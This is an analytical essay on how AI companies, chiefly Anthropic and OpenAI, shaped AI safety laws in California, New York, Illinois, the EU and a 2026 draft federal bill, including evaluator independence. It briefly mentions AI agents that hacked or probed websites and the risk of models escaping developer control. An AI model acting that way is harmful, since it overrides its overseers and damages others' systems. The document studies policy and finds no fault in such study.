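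None of this shows that Anthropic caused the change. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency and favoured checks by independent outsiders. An earlier draft of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. If the academics' report is a fair substitute for the public-interest baseline, the enacted law favours developers relative to that baseline by omitting the audits.

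Even the group behind this baseline had links to the industry. Fei-Fei Li, who helped to lead it, had founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of its leaders, joined Anthropic's trust the following year and later joined the company's staff. There is no sign that either of them biased the report, and their connections were to companies on opposite sides of the argument. But people who understand frontier AI well enough to advise a governor usually have ties to the companies that build it.

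### Amodei's own account

In December 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long post on X, replying to an advocate of AI safety laws who had accused the company of saying one thing about regulation and doing another. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

By Amodei's account, Anthropic quickly concluded that SB 1047 would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company was neutral on it. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large, and all the companies that did hated the bill. So Amodei looked for a compromise. For several weeks he spent hours a day reading the bill, talking to other companies about their objections and studying how laws had worked in other industries. He wrote several alternative designs for the bill and most of the letter requesting amendments. He also tried to persuade the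 rest of the industry to soften its opposition, and thinks he nearly succeeded. The other companies still found the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic felt it could not concede more and keep supporting it. He called Newsom to repeat that support. Amodei says one investor had made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

The account is good evidence that Amodei was sincere. It is detailed, and much of it fits the letters. A company that wanted only to defeat the bill would have found it easier to join OpenAI and Google in opposing it.

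In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that the stricter clauses were mistaken because officials might choose the wrong standards and lock the industry into bad practice. In 2026 Amodei put more weight on what could pass. Both reasons can be true, but they call for different responses. Legislators should have removed the clauses regardless of the votes if they were bad policy, but if they were good policy that other companies would not tolerate, legislators should have known that they were giving up safety in exchange for support. When a request mixes the two reasons, legislators who rely on it can't tell how strict a law Anthropic's experts would have written if they had not needed to placate anyone. Anthropic would then resemble the well-meaning but strategic developer in the formal model.

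Amodei's political judgement is hard to check. Newsom vetoed even the milder bill, which fits Amodei's belief that it needed a large company's consent, but also the view that the concessions achieved nothing. Amodei also thinks safety advocates unintentionally helped to build the coalition against regulation that dominated 2025 and 2026 by pushing too strong a bill. But the investors and companies in that coalition had their own reasons to oppose regulation, so the coalition might well have formed anyway.

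Amodei denies that Anthropic supported a watered-down law in SB 53. He says the company drafted a stronger version, which Wiener's team used as one of its sources, and that Wiener then had to compromise until at least one other large developer was neutral. If so, the law's final strictness depended largely on what another large developer would accept. Anthropic's sincerity then protected the public less than it might suggest, because it had no effect on the company whose neutrality was needed. Publishing the stronger draft would let others see how much was lost.

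### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

Anthropic did not endorse the bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company had given feedback and still had concerns. He wrote that some key definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply, and that the state might penalise a developer before it had a chance to correct a fault in its safety plan. He also worried about the effect of large fines on smaller companies. The bill's supporters accused him of misrepresenting it, since a company that has spent $100 million on training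 is not small. His first two points were ordinary drafting concerns that legislators could have fixed. His point about small companies was weak, and people at a large company find this kind of argument easy to believe because it presents a lighter rule as a benefit to others.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced the threshold based on training costs with one of $500 million in revenue. But New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version while asking for a federal law. Since Anthropic accepted 72 hours in New York, it probably needed less than the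 15 days it requested in California.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival bills in Illinois about what should happen after an AI disaster, Munis (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have limited the liability of frontier developers. Amodei says that Anthropic later played a key role in passing what he calls the strongest law in the country, and that the passage of SB 53 made it possible to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

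If he is right, a weak first law can make a stronger second one easier to pass, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 looks better than it does in the table. Illinois is also the sort of case where consulting more than one expert helps, according to Krishna and Morgan's model. When two developers disagree about liability, each has a reason to point out what is wrong with the other's bill. Legislators in California heard much less of such criticism when every large developer was pushing for a lighter law.

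### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The gap between a developer's public position and its private requests is best documented in Europe. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European Union officials a paper on the draft AI Act. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. The draft law imposed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and some legislators wanted to include general-purpose models in that class. OpenAI objected, writing, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," though it acknowledged that people could use the model in high-risk ways.

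In May 2023, a month before the paper became public, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Critics thought it was hypocritical to ask for regulation in the US after quietly resisting it in the EU.

The two positions conflict less than this suggests. GPT-3 was much weaker than the models that Altman wanted to license, and many disinterested lawyers would agree that risk depends on how people use a system. OpenAI had also written its paper before it released ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI supported a licensing system that no legislature was close to adopting, and asked for lighter duties in the AI Act and SB 1047, two bills that might soon have applied to it. Yandle's bootleggers similarly cared less about the principle of a law than about its details. An honest company could do the same, because staff notice the faults in a rule much more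 readily once they have to work out how it would burden them.

The final act, adopted in 2024, gave general-purpose models a separate set of duties instead of classing them as high-risk. The duties were stricter for the most powerful models, and the details were left to a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people took part. Companies that make general-purpose models also had dedicated workshops with the experts. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that civil society organisations had far fewer chances to influence the text.

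Developers know what testing a frontier model involves, which is a good reason to give them more time. But the experts may then hear at length why a duty is hard to meet and only briefly why it is needed. Separate workshops make this worse, because critics can't answer claims they don't hear. The EU could have kept most of the benefit by publishing the companies' arguments and inviting replies before the experts revised the draft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused, so not every company got a text it liked.

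### Research on how companies influence policy

Companies also influence legislation in less visible ways than writing letters to legislators. In interviews with 17 experts by Wei and colleagues in 2024, agenda-setting came up most often as a channel of industry influence (15 interviews), followed by advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and the management of information (9). These counts reflect the impressions of a small group and don't show which channel changes the most laws. But SB 1047 is a clear example of agenda-setting. The bill required safety plans that Anthropic described as "broadly similar in spirit" to the policies that it and other developers had already adopted. By the time legislators began to argue about penalties and deadlines, they had largely accepted that regulation would rely mainly on a document that each company writes about itself.

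That may have been the best tool available, since a state with no experience of testing AI models could hardly have written detailed standards in 2024. But using that tool means a company can influence a law before it asks for any amendments, so counting amendments will understate its influence.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. A common theory is that companies do this by overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. The study used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups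 cited significantly more research and more law.

This is reassuring about one channel, but it is much weaker evidence about influence overall, because the study measured what people sent to regulators, not what regulators did with it. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more effect on final rules than others. If that holds for AI, companies are getting more influence while offering less evidence. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often seem to mention comments to protect themselves in court.

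The sources that commenters cite can also reflect their interests. All types of commenters cited their own work, but a small group of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. An AI company that cites its own safety tests may be citing the best evidence available, since nobody else has run them, but regulators have no easy way to check it.

Tran and colleagues also describe Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's argument that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. The argument applies even to genuine safety research. A company might develop a useful test and sincerely recommend it to legislators, who then require companies to run the test instead of requiring their models to be safe. SB 53 is somewhat like this, because it makes companies follow their own frameworks without requiring the frameworks to be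 good enough. But voluntary work can also lead to stricter law. Legislators could demand safety plans in 2024 partly because companies had shown that they could write them.

### Do safety laws protect the leading companies?

Many critics of AI regulation instead accuse leading developers of wanting strict laws to keep out competitors. When Amodei argued in the New York Times in 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that his company would face less competition if he got his way. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, compares AI companies with US airlines, which gained control of their regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

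The airline comparison depends on the power to decide who may enter a market, which the state AI laws don't grant. An airline needed the board's permission to enter, so established carriers could keep a competitor out by influencing a handful of officials. California, for example, doesn't require anyone to get permission to start an AI company. The comparison fits Altman's 2023 proposal for licences much better, and critics were right to be wary of that proposal.

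Size thresholds also weaken the accusation. If a law requires a $5 million audit only from companies with revenue above $500 million, smaller companies pay nothing and every company it covers pays less than 1% of its revenue. A new competitor would therefore face the cost only after becoming a large business.

Early versions of SB 1047 deserved more suspicion. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill at first covered models above the computing threshold and some below it that might perform as well. As training became cheaper, the bill could have applied to much smaller companies. Legislators later added the $100 million floor. The argument about start-ups therefore helped improve the bill, but many opponents kept repeating it after the change.

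The companies' own behaviour is also a problem for the critics' argument. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, points out that opponents called it an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies while OpenAI, Meta and Google were all fighting it. It would be strange for three large companies to spend money defeating a law that protected them, although companies do sometimes misjudge their interests or oppose a law that would hurt their rivals even more.

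Amodei says that in 2024 he read public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as self-interested, to find out whether the critics had a point. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply it to AI makes almost no sense. In an earlier exchange on X, he called equating regulation with capture "an overly simplified picture of the world", because many people think regulation restrains corporate power.

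Size thresholds mostly answer the claim that the laws shut out competitors, at least where the thresholds are high and no licences are required. They don't answer the opposite charge, that developers have made the laws too light, and may even add to that problem if a small company builds a dangerous model. The record in California and New York gives this second charge more support. Between the first drafts and the enacted laws, legislators removed outside audits, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and most of the penalties. Each change lightened the burden on the largest developers. Some may have been improvements, but a disinterested designer probably wouldn't have wanted all of them.

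Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. A venture capital firm that owns shares in dozens of AI start-ups benefits if legislators see every safety bill as a plot by the market leaders. A large developer that wants no law at all also benefits, because the accusation discredits competitors that ask for one.

Fear of being accused of stifling competition may also change what developers ask for. An Anthropic representative said the company preferred SB 53 to SB 1047 because it didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A company that fears this criticism can avoid it by asking for higher thresholds and lighter duties, which also suit the company. Critics who attack only strict proposals therefore give developers a respectable reason to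 favour weak ones.

### Spending on elections

Companies and their investors have also begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws and favours a single national framework, started in August 2025 with support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups.

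In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei describes this kind of funding as a way to counter Leading the Future, which opposes state laws and had by then raised about six times as much as Anthropic gave. Both figures date from before most of the campaigning for the 2026 elections, so the final totals will have been higher. The difference is further evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole is using safety laws to protect itself.

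Campaign money also affects legislators who never receive any. A state senator deciding whether to restore audits to a bill can see what happened to Bores and may conclude that the clause isn't worth the risk. No developer would have to send a letter, and the senator's decision would not appear in the record of amendments.

Anthropic's donation to Public First Action raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The company may have given the money purely to get stronger laws, and the public may be better off for it. But legislators who won with the group's help will have a reason to listen to Anthropic when they decide how long a developer gets to report an incident, or who chooses its auditor. On such questions, Anthropic's interests are much closer to those of OpenAI and Google than to the public's.

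## Anthropic's draft federal AI bill of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic went from asking for changes to other people's bills to writing its own. It published proposals for a federal law in June, and in October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been sharing privately with congressional offices. Because the two documents appeared only about four months apart, the differences between them help to show what can happen when a developer turns its principles into a bill.

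### From the June proposal to Amodei's reply

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. He also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

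Alongside the essay, Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework (2026), which proposed duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results and have at least one independent evaluator review them. On 10 June, Anthropic also asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

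Two days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, as *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research organisation LawAI, took no side on whether the danger justified the order. He objected that officials were caught by surprise, improvised with powers meant for other purposes, and gave the company no due process.

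In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that they had circulated in June. BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, lists three sponsors from each party. Under the act, the Commerce Department would license independent evaluators, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

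Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October. A company spokesperson confirmed it and told Politico that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on.

The draft appalled many advocates of AI safety laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". Within days Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording on preemption (the overriding of state law).

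Bullock returned to the subject in December, writing that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about safety legislation, but that it was now time to judge the company by what it did, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei replied on 7 December with the long post in which he defended the company's record on state laws and largely disowned the federal draft.

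### The three proposals compared

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | A government agency, through standards and perhaps licences or ratings | The Commerce Department, through licences | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Grounds for a block | A significant catastrophic risk despite safeguards, or missing or inadequate reports and evaluations | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk from one of three causes |
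| Who orders a block | An agency or a court, possibly with temporary orders | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| State laws | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Congress overrides those on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Much the same, and states also can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Power to update standards | Regular reviews and perhaps agency rules | Some, through the licensing of evaluators | None for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

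Neither of the other two documents perfectly represents the public-interest baseline. A company with a stake in the rules wrote the June framework, and the FRONTIER Act is a bargain between politicians, one of whom had long wanted to override state AI laws. But Anthropic itself publicly recommended the framework, so the company can't easily dismiss it as the work of people who don't understand AI.

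Parts of the framework also offered legislators a choice. On blocking models in particular, Anthropic listed several possible arrangements and told legislators that they could start with a lighter one, so choosing a mild option was not in itself a departure from the framework.

#### Evaluators

In June Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government publish standards, explore licensing, rate evaluators on their rigour and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random. Evaluators would also have to certify their independence, but this would be only one condition of qualifying.

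Under the October draft, self-certification remained but the standards and licensing did not. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, Hashim reports. This departure favours developers, who could choose a lenient evaluator without breaking any rule, and it favours careless evaluators over careful ones. (Developers could also pay their own evaluators, which causes problems of its own.)

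Bullock had made the same argument in July about an Illinois law, so he did not devise it to embarrass Anthropic. That law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which he thought too vague to prevent a race to the bottom. Anthropic's draft would have required even less.

#### Grounds for blocking a model

The draft's thresholds were more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk using the same figures, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*. On this point, Anthropic did not ask for anything more lenient than what Congress was already considering.

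Anthropic's October draft was more lenient than the company's own June proposal. The June proposal listed four grounds for fining a developer or stopping its releases: the developer failed to complete its reports and evaluations, it used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, it denied the evaluator enough time and access, or the assessments showed a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The October draft allowed a block only for an imminent catastrophic risk arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

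Both changes in the October draft favour the developer. Suppose evaluators conclude that a new model could help a patient amateur build a biological weapon, and that someone will probably succeed within three years. Most people would call that risk significant, but a judge might not call it imminent. Now suppose the evaluators can't tell whether the model could do this, because the developer gave them two days with it. Under the June proposal, the government could have stopped the next release until the evaluators had finished their work. The October draft removed that power, so a developer would have had less reason to be open.

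Some critics also objected that the threshold was far removed from what had gone wrong in 2026. AI agents had hacked or probed several websites and platforms over the summer, apparently without killing large numbers of people or causing $1 billion in damage. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the draft was about risk and a harmless escape can reveal a serious risk, though Commerce would have had to convince a judge of that.

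#### The judge's instructions

One option in Anthropic's June framework was to let a court decide. Under that option, an agency could act quickly in an emergency by imposing a temporary restriction, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. The October draft would have required Commerce to petition a judge before stopping anything and to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings.

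The judge would then have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the drafters had not told the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. No judge could overlook that harm, since it would be the whole subject of Commerce's petition, but a judge in a close case might give extra weight to the harms that Congress had named.

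Requiring a judge's approval can keep the government from blocking safe models, but it can also let more dangerous ones through. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 frontier models are too dangerous to release. Evaluators flag 80% of these, Commerce acts on 80% of the warnings, and a judge grants 80% of Commerce's requests. The government then blocks about 10 of the 20, compared with 13 if Commerce could act alone. Suppose also that evaluators wrongly flag 10% of the 980 safe models, Commerce acts on 30% of those false alarms, and a judge grants 20% of the resulting requests. The judge reduces the number of safe models blocked from about 29 to 6.

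In this example, the judge prevents about nine needless blocks for every additional dangerous model that gets out. Having the judge is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does, on average, less than nine times as much harm as a needless block. That is probably true of a product that might crash and annoy its users, but probably not of a model that might help to kill thousands of people, especially if officials could lift a needless block within weeks. A temporary order would preserve most of the benefit of a judge with less risk of a dangerous release, so leaving it out favoured developers.

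#### State laws and later changes

Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in the company's framework. The draft fell short of that framework on evaluators and on blocking, so by Anthropic's own test it should not have overridden state law on either subject.

The laws at risk included an Illinois law that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. The draft would have replaced that law's audits with reviews by evaluators who vouched for themselves. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic had argued over the summer that only the federal government should have this power, so the clause was probably deliberate.

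Other parts followed the framework more closely. According to Cimino, states could still protect children and whistleblowers, people could still sue under state common law, and courts would resolve ambiguities in the states' favour. Most of the preemption also resembled the FRONTIER Act's. Developers gain from a single national rule, even a strict one, because they can plan around it. But this draft would have replaced stronger rules with weaker ones.

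The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. In June, Anthropic had wanted an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covered, and had accepted that agency rules might have to keep up with the technology. Bullock regards an agency's power to make such rules as the greatest advantage of the Obernolte and Trahan approach. He notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, satisfies California's law with a cursory framework, and that no one can realistically make it write a better one. Under Anthropic's draft, Congress would have had to pass a new law to fix any such problem.

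Fixed rules protect companies from officials who might tighten them unreasonably. They also prevent officials from relaxing requirements that turn out to be useless, so even developers might regret them. Still, freezing the rules most benefits companies that find the first version acceptable, and Anthropic wrote that version. Hashim considers this part of the draft indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year.

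#### Where the draft was stronger

The draft had some advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, who is otherwise scathing, praises its provisions on the security of AI companies and notes that it dealt with models escaping containment and with automated AI research.

The security rules would also protect Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so its interests coincide with the public's. The rules on automated research, however, would cover work that is central to the company's plans, and would bind Anthropic at least as tightly as its competitors. A company interested only in escaping control would have left the subject out. The drafters may well have included it because people at Anthropic are worried about it.

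### How well the defence holds up

Cimino gave the fullest defence of the draft in October, in a post that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and disputes. He wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, so his team turned it into one for a few of them. He added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Amodei went further in December, saying that the text was not a complete package or even a first draft, and that his staff had been wrong to make it look like one.

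A rough translation of the framework might easily omit the licensing of evaluators or the power to update standards without anyone having decided against them. But rough translation does not explain the additions. The draft requires courts to give evaluators' findings no deference, lists harms to the developer that a judge must consider, and bars states from suspending dangerous models. The framework contains none of these provisions, so someone had to think of them and write them down.

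Cimino wrote that the threshold came from California law, and he was right about the figures. But California uses them in SB 53, which requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks and report on them. A high figure in such a law means that companies don't have to write about smaller accidents. Using the same figure to limit the government's power to block a model prevents the government from stopping those accidents. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Mowshowitz accepts that the thresholds were always a compromise between people who wanted them lower and companies that wanted them higher.

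Both men admitted that the preemption clause was too broad. Cimino said the company would make clear that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also pointed out that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a law that doesn't constrain either state or federal regulation.

He is probably right about those members. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also agreed to limit state laws, but they got licensed evaluators and an emergency power in exchange. A developer that only wanted a bill to pass could have supported theirs and suggested improvements on security and automated research. The argument from political necessity is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the text was not a serious attempt to pass a law, because Anthropic had no need to make concessions in a text that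 was only an illustration.

Some of the criticism in December was much less fair. One user on X accused Amodei of trying to control who may develop AI, and others thought he wanted to suppress freely available models that compete with Anthropic's. But rules with size thresholds like those in the June framework would do little to stop a newcomer and would bind Anthropic immediately.

### Whether a court makes regulators more careful

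Cimino argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because halting a model is a serious step and officials might abuse the power. He compared the draft to existing arrangements for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. One could add that an agency that has to persuade a judge will gather better evidence than one whose decisions nobody reviews.

The comparison with workplaces is good, but it only partly supports him. As Mowshowitz points out, the US labour secretary must ask a court to stop an imminent danger at work, but can get a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. The order lasts at most five days, after which the employer can argue against it. Mowshowitz calls this taking the product down first and arguing later, with a fig leaf.

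Mine inspectors in the United States can order people out of a mine without a judge's prior approval if they find an imminent danger, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. So American law uses both designs for similar emergencies. Comparing accident rates would not show which works better, because mines are more dangerous than most workplaces.

The regulation of chemicals offers a warning about demanding courts. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the danger. The agency then almost never used its power to restrict chemicals until after Congress changed the law in 2016. The prospect of a strict court may have made officials more rigorous, but it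 also seems to have discouraged them from trying. Delays over AI should be shorter, because an emergency order against one model takes far less evidence than a ban on a whole class of products.

Regulators with more freedom can be slow too. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, can ground an aircraft without asking a court. In March 2019 it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX three days after a second fatal crash, when China, the European Union and many other countries had already acted. At the other extreme, the Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 from the market in June 2026 after what Politico described as a whirlwind of phone calls between officials and Anthropic's executives.

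These cases are too few and too different to settle the question. They suggest that having to go to court makes an agency prepare more thoroughly and act less often, and that its independence and access to information matter at least as much. Commerce would have had little of either under the draft. Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator were lenient, Commerce would have no evidence to take to a judge.

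### Was Anthropic protecting itself from the government?

A different explanation for the draft is that Anthropic was afraid. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government had targeted. He quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

On 10 June, Anthropic asked Congress to act. Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, one of the company's leading models. The framework therefore shows what Anthropic wanted just before the restriction, which allows a rough test of whether the restriction changed its position. The framework already contained safeguards against overreach, including the option of involving a court, perhaps because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. By October, Anthropic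 had dropped the temporary order that an agency could impose before a judge had ruled. To people at Anthropic, such an order must have looked much like the restriction on Fable 5.

Haste or a preference for easy audits seems to explain the bill's lack of licensing for evaluators better than fear of how officials would use it. The drafters may have feared that officials would withdraw the licence of an evaluator that had cleared a company they disliked. But the drafters also left out minimum qualifications, which Congress could write into the law itself without giving officials any discretion over them.

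The draft might not even have protected Anthropic very well. It would have barred any department other than Commerce from suspending a model, but Commerce had imposed the June restrictions. Cimino added that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. If so, officials could have imposed the same restrictions again.

A designer with no stake in the rules would share some of Anthropic's fear. Users lose a service when the government blocks a model without good reason, and officials who can stop any model can use the threat to extract unrelated favours. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had shown that the danger was real. Bullock concluded that Congress should create a proper procedure, with evidence, licensed auditors and clear rules. Mowshowitz likewise wants a formal way to take a model down quickly and a quick way for the developer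 to challenge the removal.

The designer would also worry about the opposite mistake of leaving the government too little power. Anthropic's staff had seen what a sudden block does to a company, its customers and their own work, but they had never seen one of their models cause a catastrophe. People tend to guard against the disaster they remember, and the company also had a financial reason to guard against another block. An honest drafter could keep adding protections against an unreasonable government without noticing how little power they left a reasonable one.

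This explanation makes the draft more sympathetic and bad faith less likely, but it does not bring the draft any closer to the public-interest baseline. It also suggests how a government can unintentionally produce weaker safety proposals. When officials acted arbitrarily against one developer, they gave its staff a respectable argument for restricting all later officials, including careful ones.

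### The chief executive who had not read it

Amodei wrote that he had not read the draft because it wasn't a major attempt to pass a law. If it had been one, like California's SB 1047, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress in Washington and probably published the text. His staff had gone beyond their intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He accepted that the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility.

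There is no strong reason to disbelieve him. Chief executives don't read everything their companies send to legislators, and saying he had read the draft would have been no more embarrassing than admitting he hadn't. If he is telling the truth, his essay in June was sincere and he did not intend the clauses that contradicted it. Critics who treat the draft as proof that he never meant the essay are going too far.

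But his sincerity then did nothing to protect the public from the draft, because legislators received only the text. The people who wrote it may have been just as sincere, but part of the job of a policy team or its lawyers is to protect the company, so they will naturally ask how a hostile official might misuse each power. Each safeguard they add can be reasonable on its own. The company can end up asking for a weak law without anyone deciding that it should, and people may not notice unless someone compares the finished text with the original proposal.

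People at Anthropic described the same bill differently. In October the spokesperson said that it represented the framework and that Congress should act on its policies. A few days later Cimino called it a translation that left some things out and needed improvement. In December Amodei said it was not even a first draft. Each may have been describing the bill honestly as they saw it, but a congressional aide who received it in September would have had no way to tell which description was right.

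The offices' request for the text also matters, because legislators who start from a developer's draft may inherit its omissions, such as the lack of required qualifications for evaluators. Mowshowitz objects to the draft partly because it could have served as a template or an anchor for negotiations. Congress was far from agreement at the time. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee, and senators from both parties were negotiating a separate bill.

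The correction began only after someone leaked the draft. Within about three days of Politico's report, after lawyers and advocates had examined the text in public, Anthropic said it would revise the preemption clause. The company employs many people who care about AI safety, and its framework was available to all of them, but their good intentions had not led to this correction while the draft was private. Perhaps few of them knew that the draft existed. Anthropic could avoid the problem next time by publishing any legislative text when it first sends it to an office and explaining each departure from its public proposals.

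Amodei has promised to take part personally in lobbying on state and federal bills in the coming months. That should help with clauses that contradict what he believes, but less with clauses that favour Anthropic and that he sincerely thinks are right. He says he wrote most of the company's 2024 letter on SB 1047, and most of its requests would have made the law easier on developers.

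## Evaluators chosen and paid by the companies they evaluate

Anthropic's draft would have let developers hire evaluators who vouched for their own competence. The public relies on independent evaluators because developers can't reliably judge themselves. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator may influence the evaluator's judgement too. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution auditors in western India.

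### When factories stopped hiring their own auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to file a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory chooses the auditor and pays for the report. The system has safeguards on paper. The state's pollution regulator certifies the auditors and can strike off any who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

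Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 randomly chosen plants under the normal system. For the other 233, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks also earned more.

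To find out how accurate normal audits were, the researchers had the same colleges make surprise visits to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors.

| Plants that hired their own auditors | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Readings of all pollutants above the legal limit | About 16% | 44% |

About 29% of all readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Under the new system, this fell by roughly 80%, to about 5%.

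Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Some auditors probably measured nothing. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, and the researchers paid 45,000.

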